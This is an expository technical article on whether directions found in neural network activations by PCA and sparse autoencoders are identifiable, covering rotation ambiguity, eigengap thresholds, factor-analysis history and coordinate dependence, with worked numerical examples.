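# Identifiability of directions in neural network activations: principal components, independent components and sparse dictionaries

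## Activation vectors, principal components and identifiability

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own activation vector at every layer. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of networks, including what these numbers encode. The individual entries of the vector, called neurons, are poor units of analysis because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated things. There is also no reason to start with individual entries in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that no operation in the residual stream singles out the coordinate axes.

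So researchers look at directions instead. A direction is a unit vector v in activation space, and the reading of an activation vector h along it is the dot product v·h. According to the linear representation hypothesis, some directions represent properties a person could name, such as the text being in French. The reading would then measure how strongly the property is present, and adding a multiple of v to h would shift the network's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts work this way, from a strong version, in which all of them do. Successful linear classifiers and steering experiments support the weak version, but the strong version has known counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces. Even if a direction steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, the model may also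 represent refusal through other structures.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this to represent far more features than a layer has dimensions. Three features can, for instance, be represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and a threshold at zero identifies the active one. If all three are active at equal strength, they sum to the zero vector, which is also the result when none is active. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. It predicts neurons that respond to several things, but such neurons can also arise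 when the features do not outnumber the neurons.

### Principal component analysis

The first version of principal component analysis (PCA) dates from 1901, and by 1991 Elman was using it to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Researchers now use it in a similar way. They feed a model many unlabelled inputs, collect the activation vectors, and look for structure in them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the hope behind this, that structure in the activations corresponds to structure in the computation.

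1. Collect activation vectors from one place in the network, compute their mean, and subtract it from each of them.
2. Form the covariance matrix C. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of the centred coordinates i and j, so the diagonal holds the variances.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C and their eigenvalues.
4. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first. These are the principal components, and an analyst usually keeps only the first few.

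Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes both its direction and its length. An eigenvector of a matrix C is a non-zero vector u that C only scales, so that Cu = λu, where the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Suppose two-dimensional activations have variance 5 in each coordinate and covariance 4 between the coordinates, so that their covariance matrix C has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Multiplying (1, 0) by C gives (5, 4), which points in a different direction. Multiplying (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which is nine times as long in the same direction, and multiplying (1, −1) gives (1, −1) again. The principal components are therefore (1, 1) and (1, −1), each scaled to unit length, with eigenvalues 9 and 1.

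Each eigenvalue is also the variance along its eigenvector, because the readings along a unit direction v have variance vᵀCv, which equals λ when v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The variance along any other direction is a weighted average of their eigenvalues and cannot exceed the largest. The first component is therefore the direction of greatest variance, the second has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. In the example, the first component explains 9/10, or 90 per cent, of the variance.

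None of the four steps uses information about meaning or about what later layers do with the activations. The method forces the components to be perpendicular, whether or not the underlying features are. Variance is also a rough guide because, as Barez and colleagues note, much of the information of interest matters only in some contexts or in some regions of the space.

### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

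PCA also cannot return more components than there are dimensions. If superposition holds, the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so PCA cannot give each feature its own component. Sharkey and colleagues give this as a main reason for the field's move to sparse dictionaries.

A dictionary is a set of directions called atoms. There can be more atoms than dimensions in the activation space. If the matrix D has one atom per column, a weighted sum of the atoms approximates an activation vector h as h ≈ Dz, where z contains the weights.

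The list of weights z is a sparse code when nearly all its entries are zero. Each activation vector is then a weighted sum of a few atoms, and the set of atoms varies from vector to vector.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary and a fast way to compute the codes. Its encoder turns h into z, usually by a linear map followed by a function that sets most entries to zero, and its decoder multiplies z by D. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖h − Dz‖² and keeps z sparse, either by penalizing the size of its entries or by setting all but the k largest to zero.

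### Identifiability

Both methods produce a list of directions. If many other lists would fit the data just as well, there is less reason to trust the one produced.

Suppose each activation vector is a weighted sum h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the weights z are unobserved variables called sources, and each d is the direction in which its source pushes the activations. We also make some assumptions, for instance that the sources are independent or that few are active at once. A candidate set of directions and sources fits if it satisfies these assumptions and produces exactly the observed distribution of activation vectors. The directions are identifiable if, given unlimited data, all the candidates that fit have the same directions, up to a stated list of harmless changes. If the directions are not identifiable, more data cannot help, because candidates with different directions produce the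 same distribution.

Reordering the sources is harmless because it leaves their sum unchanged. Rescaling is also harmless, since doubling d₁ and halving z₁ gives the same h. Analysts remove this freedom by giving every direction unit length. In SAEs, this convention also prevents training from lowering the sparsity penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the atoms to match, which would not make the codes any sparser.

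Much the same is true of sign, because flipping the signs of d₁ and z₁ together leaves their product unchanged. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) give the example of an object's horizontal position in a scene, which could be measured from left to right or from right to left, with no reasonable way to prefer one. This freedom exists only if the weights can be negative. Most SAEs don't allow negative weights, so an atom and its opposite count as separate atoms, and trained dictionaries often contain both.

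Other changes are harmful. A decomposition may split one source into several fragments, which *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) treats as an obstacle to finding a minimal and unique set of features. A rotation is worse because it can mix every source into every component, so that no label still applies. PCA uses only the covariance matrix, which is not enough to rule out a rotation.

### Stability, recovery and use

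Three claims about the directions a decomposition method returns are easy to confuse, but each needs separate evidence. Stability means that repeated runs return the same directions. Recovery means that the directions match the sources that generated the data. Use means that the network computes with those directions.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues call stability statistical identifiability and recovery structural identifiability. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives a formal definition of stability for SAEs. The model is nearly identifiable if, when two SAEs are trained independently on unlimited data from the same distribution, some reordering and sign-flipping of the atoms makes both their dictionaries and their codes agree within a small tolerance. The definition includes the codes because two SAEs can share a dictionary and still describe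 the same activation vector with different atoms.

A method cannot guarantee recovery unless it is stable. If every run is sure to land within ε of the true directions, after harmless changes, then any two runs are within 2ε of each other. So if two runs differ by more than 2ε, at least one of them is more than ε from the true directions. The other may be close, but the method gives no way to tell which one it is. This matters for SAEs, whose dictionaries can differ substantially from one random seed to the next.

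A stable method may still fail to recover the source directions, as the small PCA example shows. Suppose two independent sources, each with variance 1, push the activations along (2, 1) and (1, 2). The covariance matrix again has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Given enough data, PCA will return (1, 1) and (1, −1) every time, up to length and sign, but neither is a source direction. The first is about 18 degrees from both source directions and mixes the two sources equally, while the second measures the difference between them. The runs agree perfectly, so comparing them would not alert the analyst to the error.

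Neither claim shows that the network uses the direction. Suppose the rest of the network depends on these activations only through 2h₁ − h₂. Moving along (1, 2) leaves that quantity unchanged, so the second source has no effect on the output, even if a better method than PCA finds (1, 2) in every run and correctly identifies it as a source. The network reads from the direction (2, −1), which is neither a source direction nor a principal component. Moving the activations along the first component, (1, 1), also changes the output, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that a direction is a source or that it is the one the network reads from.

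Each claim needs different evidence. Testing whether a direction is stable requires only a second run and a comparison. Testing whether the network uses it requires interventions, and Barez and colleagues list three tests: whether removing a feature removes the corresponding behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether the effect is confined to the concept in the label. Even when a feature passes these tests, Sharkey and colleagues caution that directions in activation space are what the network's mechanisms act on, not the mechanisms themselves, which are in the weights and nonlinearities.

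Recovery is difficult to assess in a language model because the true sources of its activations are unknown. The sources are known in synthetic data, but *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) warns that each recovery score builds in its own assumptions about how the sources are distributed and how many there are. A real network may also have no privileged set of sources to find. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) takes roughly this view. It holds that an identifiability result recovers a class of equivalent descriptions, and that the class need not correspond to any true generating factors as long as it preserves the relations that the data support and that stay stable across environments. This position is coherent, but someone who holds it cannot claim that a component is the model's own variable for something.

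### Fixed meaning

Analysts commonly name a component by ranking texts by their values along it and describing what the top ten or so have in common. A component has a fixed meaning if it corresponds to the same property of the input across samples, coordinate systems, datasets and training runs.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how naming a neuron from its top-scoring sentences can go wrong. They took neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, and collected its top-scoring sentences from several datasets. The sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. In those from novels, somebody was taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Each dataset on its own would have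 supported a confident label, but the labels would have been unrelated.

The model was the same throughout, so the change came from the texts. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and the sentences that score highest along a direction come from a different neighbourhood in each. Neighbouring sentences tend to resemble one another, so the top ten usually look coherent. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked this with annotators who did not know whether a set of ten sentences was top-scoring or drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, against 14 per cent of the randomly drawn sets. The sample was small, with 25 neurons and 33 random directions in one model, but if a labelling method works as well on random directions as on neurons, its labels are not evidence that the neurons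 are special. The patterns were not entirely illusory, since the frequency of some words did rise or fall steadily along a neuron's direction, in some cases in more than one dataset.

Neuron 221's label changed even though its identifiability was never in question. The neuron is a coordinate of the activation vector, so it is the same on every run and does not have to be estimated. The label of a component that PCA or an SAE has estimated from data can change in the same way, and it can also change because the estimated direction itself may differ between runs.

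## What a covariance matrix determines and what it leaves free

PCA uses only the covariance matrix C of the activations. If the eigenvalues of C all differ, the principal components are unique up to sign. The common complaint that PCA's axes are arbitrary, because any rotation of them would do equally well, is therefore wrong as a general claim. Even when the components are unique, C does not determine the sources that produced the data, because sources that differ by a rotation can give the same C.

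### Captured variance selects a subspace

Suppose an analyst wants to keep k perpendicular unit directions and puts them in the columns of a matrix W. The variance along a column w is wᵀCw, so the total variance the columns capture is

trace(WᵀCW),

where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Now replace W by WR, where R is any k × k rotation. The new columns are again perpendicular unit vectors, and they span the same subspace. Because trace(XY) = trace(YX) and RRᵀ = I,

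trace(RᵀWᵀCWR) = trace(WᵀCWRRᵀ) = trace(WᵀCW).

The total has not changed. Neither has the reconstruction error, since rebuilding h from its k readings gives WWᵀh, and (WR)(WR)ᵀ = WWᵀ.

Maximizing captured variance selects a k-dimensional subspace but no particular axes within it. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, with orthonormal eigenvectors u₁, u₂, …, and let cⱼ be the squared length of the projection of uⱼ onto the subspace. Each cⱼ is between 0 and 1, they add up to k, and the captured variance is λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + …. This sum is largest when c₁ through cₖ are 1 and the rest are 0, so the span of the first k eigenvectors captures the most variance. It is the only subspace that does so if λₖ is strictly larger than λₖ₊₁.

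Suppose three-dimensional activations have uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9, 4 and 1. The plane that captures the most variance contains the first two coordinate axes, which capture 9 and 4, for a total of 13. If the analyst rotates both axes by 45 degrees within the plane, each captures 6.5, and the total is still 13.

*σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023) describes how this freedom affects linear autoencoders, networks that compress h to k numbers with one linear map and rebuild it with another. Training one to minimize squared error leads to the same subspace as PCA, but the objective does not favour the eigenvectors, so the learned directions are linear combinations of them. Two training runs can therefore produce identical reconstructions with no learned direction in common.

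### The ordering rule selects the axes

PCA maximizes total variance and also orders its directions by variance, greatest first. In the example with variances 9, 4 and 1, the 45-degree axes are not principal components, because the variance along each is 6.5 and the first principal component has variance 9.

Equivalently, readings along different components must be uncorrelated. Readings along the two 45-degree axes have covariance (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5. When the eigenvalues differ, every rotation within the plane makes the readings correlated, except those that only swap the axes or flip their signs. Putting the larger variance first rules out the swap, so only the signs remain free.

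Any rotation is as good as any other for a linear autoencoder, but for PCA this holds only when the eigenvalues are equal.

### The same covariance from different sources

Unique components would be good news if they had to be the sources, but they don't. Let the sources z be uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, and let the columns of a matrix A be the directions in which they push the activations. The length of a column then carries the strength of its source. Since h = Az, the covariance matrix is

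C = E[hhᵀ] = A E[zzᵀ] Aᵀ = AAᵀ,

where E denotes the average over the data. For any rotation R,

(AR)(AR)ᵀ = ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ.

The matrix AR gives another set of source directions, with sources Rᵀz. These sources are also uncorrelated with variance 1, and they generate the same activations because (AR)(Rᵀz) = Az. A method that uses only C therefore cannot distinguish A from AR.

If there are as many sources as dimensions and A is invertible, every square matrix B with BBᵀ = C equals A times a rotation. That rotation is A⁻¹B, which gives the identity when multiplied by its own transpose. The number of unknowns is consistent with this. In d dimensions, A has d² entries, but the symmetric matrix C has only d(d + 1)/2 distinct ones. The difference, d(d − 1)/2, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation, which is one in a plane and about 8.4 million in a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

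PCA returns one member of this family by choosing the R that makes the columns of AR perpendicular. When the eigenvalues differ, this choice is unique up to order and sign. It is unique because PCA requires perpendicular columns, and the data do not show that the sources meet this requirement.

### A two-source example

Suppose two independent sources, each with variance 1, push the activations along the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are about 53 degrees apart. The covariance matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. The principal components are proportional to (2, 1) and (1, −2).

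Adding the source directions gives (1.6, 0.8), which is proportional to (2, 1). Subtracting them gives (0.4, −0.8), which is proportional to (1, −2). The components therefore point along the sum and difference of the source directions. The reading along the first component is 0.89(z₁ + z₂), and the reading along the second is 0.45(z₁ − z₂). If an analyst names the first component after the texts that score highest on it, those will mostly be texts where both sources are large.

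The components are also stable across samples because the eigenvalues are far apart. By the standard large-sample formula for Gaussian data, the first component estimated from 1,000 independent samples would have a standard error of about 1 degree. Repeated estimates would therefore be close to (2, 1), which is 27 degrees from either source.

These three pairs of directions, with lengths that carry the strengths of the sources, all give the same covariance matrix:

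| Description | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| The actual sources | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| The principal components | (1.13, 0.57) | (0.28, −0.57) |
| Another rotation | (1.08, 0.64) | (0.44, −0.48) |

Only the actual sources in this table have equal strengths, so an analyst who already knew that the strengths were equal could identify the sources. This works because a plane has only one free angle. In d dimensions, equal strengths give d − 1 equations, far fewer than the d(d − 1)/2 free angles.

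The same even mixing occurs for any two uncorrelated sources of equal strength. If their unit directions have cosine c, the principal components lie along the sum and the difference of those directions, with eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c. This holds even when c is tiny. For example, if the directions are 84 degrees apart (c ≈ 0.1), the first component still lies halfway between them, 42 degrees from each.

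### When the components are the sources

There is a special case in which PCA does recover the sources. It requires uncorrelated sources, perpendicular directions and distinct variances. If d₁, d₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors and the sources along them have variances s₁², s₂², …, then

C = s₁²d₁d₁ᵀ + s₂²d₂d₂ᵀ + ….

Multiplying C by d₁ removes every term but the first and leaves s₁²d₁. Each source direction is therefore an eigenvector, with the variance of its source as the eigenvalue. If the variances all differ, these are the only eigenvectors, so PCA returns the sources. Kanavati and colleagues point out that this works even for Gaussian sources, which methods that search for statistical independence cannot separate. If some of the variances are equal, PCA still recovers each direction whose variance is unique, but only the subspace that the others span.

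The covariance matrix is not enough to determine whether these conditions hold. The earlier matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) came from sources that PCA failed to recover. The same matrix could come from perpendicular sources along (1, 1) and (1, −1) with variances 9 and 1, which PCA would recover. It could also come from two sources along the coordinate axes, each with variance 5 and correlated at 0.8, which PCA would not recover. Checking that the component readings are uncorrelated doesn't help, because PCA makes them uncorrelated whatever the sources are.

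Principal components can lie close to sources that are not quite perpendicular if the variances are well separated. If the directions 84 degrees apart in the earlier example instead have variances 4 and 1, the first component lies about 2 degrees from the stronger source and the second about 8 degrees from the weaker one. The first few components of a real network's activations could therefore closely match a few strong, nearly perpendicular sources. This is unlikely to hold for every component. Barez and colleagues note that the features underlying neural activations are often correlated or partly overlapping, and under superposition there are too many of them to all be perpendicular.

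Superposition makes the ambiguity worse, because the covariance matrix doesn't even determine how many sources there are. Three uncorrelated sources with variance 1, along directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, produce activations with covariance matrix 1.5 × I. Two uncorrelated sources with variance 1.5 along perpendicular directions in that plane produce the same matrix.

### The argument in factor analysis

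Psychologists argued about this rotation for most of the twentieth century. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) traces the dispute to the methods that Louis Thurstone developed in the 1930s to explain many test scores by a few underlying factors. An analyst might reduce many students' exam answers to two dimensions, rotate the axes, and decide that one axis measures linguistic intelligence and the other logical-mathematical intelligence. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin showed that if the factors are Gaussian, every rotation fits the data equally well. The statistician Cosma Shalizi later asked how anyone could interpret factors that can be rotated freely.

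Textbooks report the theorem but still recommend rotation, because it often makes factors easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng argue that rotation is justified when the factors are not Gaussian, because varimax, a popular rotation method, can then use information beyond the covariance.

Naming a factor in factor analysis is similar to labelling a neuron. *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024) describes how the analyst finds the questionnaire items with large weights on a factor and names the factor after their content, so that a factor with several items about anxiety becomes an anxiety factor. Rotating the factors changes those weights, and therefore the name, but does not change the covariance that the model implies.

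Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to language models. In *From Directions to Regions*, they fitted mixtures of factor analysers to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activations for each fit. Each mixture divides activation space into up to 32,000 regions and gives each region a centre and a ten-dimensional subspace of variation around it. Within a region, the covariance is WWᵀ plus a diagonal noise matrix, so replacing W by WR leaves it unchanged. Shafran and colleagues note this and conclude that the meaningful object is the subspace, not any one of its ten axes.

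They still labelled individual axes. For each axis in a sample of regions, an automated pipeline took the 12 texts with the highest values and the 12 with the lowest, and classified what they had in common as semantic or syntactic. The language model and the human annotators could both use the label "no pattern", but did not use it often. This is weak evidence that individual axes are meaningful, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns along random directions in BERT about as often as along neurons. A rotated set of axes would probably have received labels too. Rotating the axes does not affect the steering results in which the method mostly outperformed sparse autoencoders, because the steering used the centres of the regions.

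### Equal eigenvalues

So far the eigenvalues have differed. If two of them are equal, the components themselves become arbitrary. Suppose u₂ and u₃ are perpendicular eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue λ. Then for any numbers a and b,

C(au₂ + bu₃) = λ(au₂ + bu₃),

so every direction in their plane is an eigenvector, and the ordering rule cannot choose among directions that all have the same variance.

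The plane is still unique. We can describe it without choosing axes by using its projector, P = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. Multiplying an activation vector by P gives the part of it that lies in the plane. Rotating the pair turns U into UR and leaves P unchanged, for the same reason that rotating W left WWᵀ unchanged.

Pinto and Dias (2026) build a reporting rule on this distinction in *Claim-Specific Admissibility of PCA Biplot Interpretations*. A biplot is a chart showing the measured variables as arrows in the plane of two components, and researchers in many fields draw scientific conclusions from the angles between the arrows. Pinto and Dias propose judging each conclusion separately against three conditions. The matrix behind the chart must measure what the conclusion is about, which depends partly on whether the analyst has rescaled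 the variables. Any axis or subspace the conclusion refers to must be unique, and the two displayed dimensions must preserve the relationship in question closely enough.

One constructed case has four variables with variance 1, of which only the third and fourth are correlated, at 0.5. The eigenvalues are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The first component is the sum of the two correlated variables and the last is their difference, and both are unique. Components 2 and 3 share an eigenvalue, so they can be any perpendicular pair in the plane of the first two variables. An interpretation of component 2 alone therefore describes an arbitrary axis, but statements about the plane, or about the first and last components, can still be sound.

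The same case shows how a correct chart can mislead. In all four dimensions, the arrows for the two correlated variables are 60 degrees apart, because the cosine of the angle equals their correlation of 0.5. In a chart of components 1 and 2, the arrows coincide, because the direction that separates them is component 4, which has the smallest eigenvalue. A reader of such a chart could therefore mistake two neurons with a correlation of 0.5 for duplicates.

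Pinto and Dias acknowledge that each part of their framework is old. Their cases also use exact covariance matrices, so they don't address the problem analysts face in practice, that eigenvalues computed from a sample are never exactly equal.

### Close eigenvalues in a finite sample

Because sample eigenvalues are never exactly tied, PCA software always returns definite axes, whether or not they correspond to anything in the underlying distribution. In *The curse of isotropy*, Szwagier and Pennec (2023) drew 25 samples from a two-dimensional Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and ran PCA on each. The components pointed in widely different directions. Each new sample produces a new pair of axes, however many points it contains.

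Running PCA again on the same data would not reveal the problem. Kanavati and colleagues note in a footnote that sample eigenvalues always differ slightly, so a solver can return the same arbitrary rotation each time. A useful stability check needs new data, or at least a resampled dataset.

With eigenvalues that are close but unequal, the components do settle down eventually, and the Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 limits how far off they can be in the meantime. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient form. Let Ĉ be the sample covariance matrix, and let θ be the angle between its jth eigenvector and the true one. Then

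sin θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

The norm ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the largest error in the sample variance along any unit direction. The denominator is the smaller of the two eigengaps on either side of λⱼ, or the only gap for the first component. This version of the theorem uses only the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix in the denominator, so the condition doesn't depend on the sample, whereas the classical version mixes true and sample eigenvalues.

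The bound is a worst case, but it can be fairly close to the actual error. Yu and colleagues give an example with true eigenvalues 3 and 1 in which the bound is exactly twice the sine of the actual angle. They also show that an error slightly larger than half the gap can rotate a component by 90 degrees. This happens when sampling error pushes the smaller eigenvalue above the larger, which swaps the order of the two components.

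Subspaces have a similar bound with a different denominator. In the form that *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses, the largest angle Θ between the true and the estimated span of the first k components satisfies

sin Θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

The only eigenvalue gap that affects the bound for a subspace is the one between the eigenvalues inside it and those outside. Suppose the eigenvalues are 9, 8.9 and 1, and the sampling error is 0.1. For the first component alone, the bound on the sine of the error angle is 0.2/0.1 = 2, which is no restriction because a sine never exceeds 1. For the plane of the first two components, the bound is 0.2/7.9, which limits the error to less than 1.5 degrees, although the two components may be rotated by any amount within that plane.

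### How large a gap is large enough

The Davis–Kahan bound depends on the true covariance matrix, which the analyst does not have. Szwagier and Pennec offer a rule that needs only the sample eigenvalues and the number of samples n. They compare two Gaussian models of the data, one in which all eigenvalues differ and one in which a neighbouring pair is equal. The model with distinct eigenvalues always fits at least as well because it has more free parameters. To decide whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters, they choose the model with the lower Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is the number of parameters times ln n, minus twice the log-likelihood.

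Setting two eigenvalues of a covariance matrix equal removes two parameters, the second eigenvalue and the angle that fixes the axes within their plane, which no longer affects the distribution. *Eigengap Sparsity for Covariance Parsimony* (2025) explains the general case, in which a covariance matrix with repeated eigenvalues needs fewer parameters because the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue can rotate freely within the subspace they span.

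Let δ be the relative eigengap, the difference between two neighbouring sample eigenvalues divided by the larger. Szwagier and Pennec show that the model with equal eigenvalues wins when

δ < 2(1 − n^(2/n) + n^(1/n) √(n^(2/n) − 1)).

For large n the right-hand side is close to 2√(2 ln n / n), and it does not depend on the dimension of the data. At 1,000 samples the threshold is 21 per cent, so the rule treats eigenvalues of 1 and 0.8, which are 20 per cent apart, as equal.

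Szwagier and Pennec drew samples from a Gaussian distribution with eigenvalues 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0.5. The criterion grouped the first four eigenvalues as equal with fewer than about 70 samples, the first three with up to about 600, and the first two with up to about 6,000. It separated all five only with more samples than that. In all but one of the classic public datasets they tested, some neighbouring eigenvalues fell below the threshold, in several cases among the leading components that scientists usually interpret.

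Other criteria are more lenient. At 1,000 samples, the threshold is 12 per cent under the Akaike information criterion, which penalises parameters less, and 8.6 per cent under a rule of thumb that climate researchers took from a 1982 paper by North and colleagues. A lower threshold misses fewer real differences between eigenvalues but accepts more false ones. If two eigenvalues of Gaussian data are truly equal, the sample gap will exceed 21 per cent in about one in 1,000 datasets of that size, 12 per cent in about one in seven, and 8.6 per cent in more than one in three. The lenient rules therefore often accept axes that are only sampling noise.

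The strict rule errs in the opposite direction. If the true gap is 21 per cent, the direction of the component within the plane has a standard error of about 8 degrees, which may be accurate enough for many purposes. Failing the test shows that the data do not justify the extra parameters, not that the axes are arbitrary.

Interpretability researchers usually have far more than 1,000 activation vectors. With one million independent samples, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. Whether that is small enough to separate neighbouring eigenvalues depends on how quickly they decline. If the jth eigenvalue is proportional to 1/j, the relative gap between neighbours is 1/(j + 1), which drops below the threshold at about the 95th component. From there on, the rule cannot distinguish any eigenvalue from the next. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, these components would hold about 42 per cent of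 the variance. Even 100 million samples would move the limit only to about the 820th component.

This calculation assumes a Gaussian model and a particular spectrum, and estimates from a real network could be less precise. Tokens from the same document share a topic, an author and much of their context, so a million tokens contain less information about the covariance than a million independent samples would. If they were equivalent to 10,000 independent samples, the threshold would be about 8 per cent and the limit would fall to the 12th component. Activations may also have heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution, which would make covariance estimates noisier.

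With a million independent Gaussian samples, the estimated 95th component would still be meaningful, typically off by about 10 degrees when mixing with all the other components is included. The error grows gradually with component rank, and in this example it would become severe only after several hundred components.

### Interpreting subspaces

Szwagier and Pennec propose that when components have eigenvalues that are too close, analysts should interpret the subspace those components span instead of the individual components. In their method, principal subspace analysis, the analyst computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors as usual, groups neighbouring eigenvalues with small gaps, replaces each group by its average, and then studies each group's subspace as a whole.

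The simple rule puts a long sequence of eigenvalues into one group if every neighbouring pair is within the threshold, even though the first and last may differ greatly. With eigenvalues proportional to 1/j, it would join the 95th to the 950th, which is ten times smaller. Szwagier and Pennec recognize the problem and suggest merging the closest eigenvalues step by step, then using the BIC to choose among the resulting groupings. *Parsimonious Gaussian mixture models with piecewise-constant eigenvalue profiles* (2025) extends the idea of equal eigenvalues to mixtures of Gaussians, where each cluster has its own covariance matrix.

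One way to study a subspace is to generate points throughout it and look for what they share. Szwagier and Pennec did this with 500 small patches cut from photographs of flowers. The individual components showed nothing recognizable, but the first two together, and the next three together, produced families of smooth patterns in which rotating one pattern gave another member of the family. A description such as "smooth variation at any orientation" therefore applies to the whole subspace and not to any single axis.

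The other option is to look for more readable axes inside the subspace. In a synthetic test, Szwagier and Pennec built images from known patterns, some of which had equal variance. PCA returned mixtures of the equal-variance patterns, and rotating the components within each two-dimensional subspace brought them closer to the originals. With 31 photographs of one person's face, rotating components 2 to 4 turned blurry images into clearer ones. The synthetic test is better evidence because the right answer was known. The face rotation was chosen to make the images more interpretable, so their clarity is weak evidence that it found anything real. Any such rotation also relies on a criterion other than covariance, so it needs its own justification.

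An analyst can study a subspace of network activations without choosing axes within it. If P is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace, the length of Ph measures how much of an activation vector h lies in it, and replacing h by h − Ph removes that part from the network's computation. P is the same for every choice of axes, so a finding such as "removing this plane stops the model from tracking number agreement" would not depend on an arbitrary rotation.

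Even a well-estimated subspace may not fully contain the source directions. If there are k sources, fewer than the number of dimensions, and the noise is equally strong in every direction, the first k components span the same subspace as the sources, and only the directions within it remain unknown. If the sources outnumber the dimensions, as they do under the superposition hypothesis, they span the whole space, and source directions can lie partly outside any smaller subspace that PCA selects. In the two-source example, keeping only the first component retains 80 per cent of the variance, but neither source lies along the remaining line.

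## How components change with coordinates, scaling and data

PCA requires a definition of length and angle as well as data. Measuring variance along a unit direction requires a rule for which vectors have length 1, and making components perpendicular requires a rule for angles. An inner product supplies both rules. The usual choice is the dot product aᵀb. Any other inner product has the form aᵀGb, where G is a symmetric matrix and the squared length aᵀGa is positive for every non-zero vector a.

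The two sources from the previous section push the activations along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If we double the second coordinate of every activation vector, we lose no information, because halving it restores the original. The sources still have variance 1, but they now push along (1, 0) and (0.6, 1.6), and the covariance matrix has rows (1.36, 0.96) and (0.96, 2.56). The reading along the first principal component changes from 0.89(z₁ + z₂) to 0.48z₁ + 1.69z₂, and the second source's share of its variance rises from half to 92 per cent. An analyst who labels the component from its top-scoring texts would therefore probably choose a different label.

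If h becomes Mh for an invertible matrix M, the covariance matrix C becomes MCMᵀ. When M is a rotation, the components rotate with the data and every reading stays the same. Multiplying all coordinates by one constant leaves the component directions unchanged. Other choices of M usually change the components. Since ‖Mh‖² = hᵀMᵀMh, running PCA on Mh is equivalent to running it on h with the inner product defined by G = MᵀM.

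An analyst who can choose M freely can get almost any result from PCA. The new coordinates can be any set of uncorrelated readings, as many as there are dimensions, each multiplied by a constant so that their variances all differ. The new covariance matrix is then diagonal with distinct entries, so PCA returns exactly these readings. Uncorrelated sources are one such set, so PCA can recover them in some coordinates, but finding those coordinates requires already knowing the sources.

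Rescaling coordinates can change the leading subspace as well as the individual components, so interpreting subspaces instead of single components does not solve this problem, although it helps when eigenvalues are close. In the earlier example with variances 9, 4 and 1, the leading plane contains the first two coordinate axes. Multiplying the third coordinate by 4 raises its variance to 16, and the leading plane then contains the first and third axes.

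### Models with the same output and different coordinates

The coordinates would matter less if the network's behaviour fixed them. In the last layer of a language model it does not. Let f(x) be the final activation vector for a text x, called its embedding, and let g(y) be a vector that the model stores for each token y, called its unembedding. The dot product f(x)ᵀg(y) is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Now replace f by Mf and g by M⁻ᵀg, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of M. The two changes cancel:

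(Mf)ᵀ(M⁻ᵀg) = fᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀg = fᵀg.

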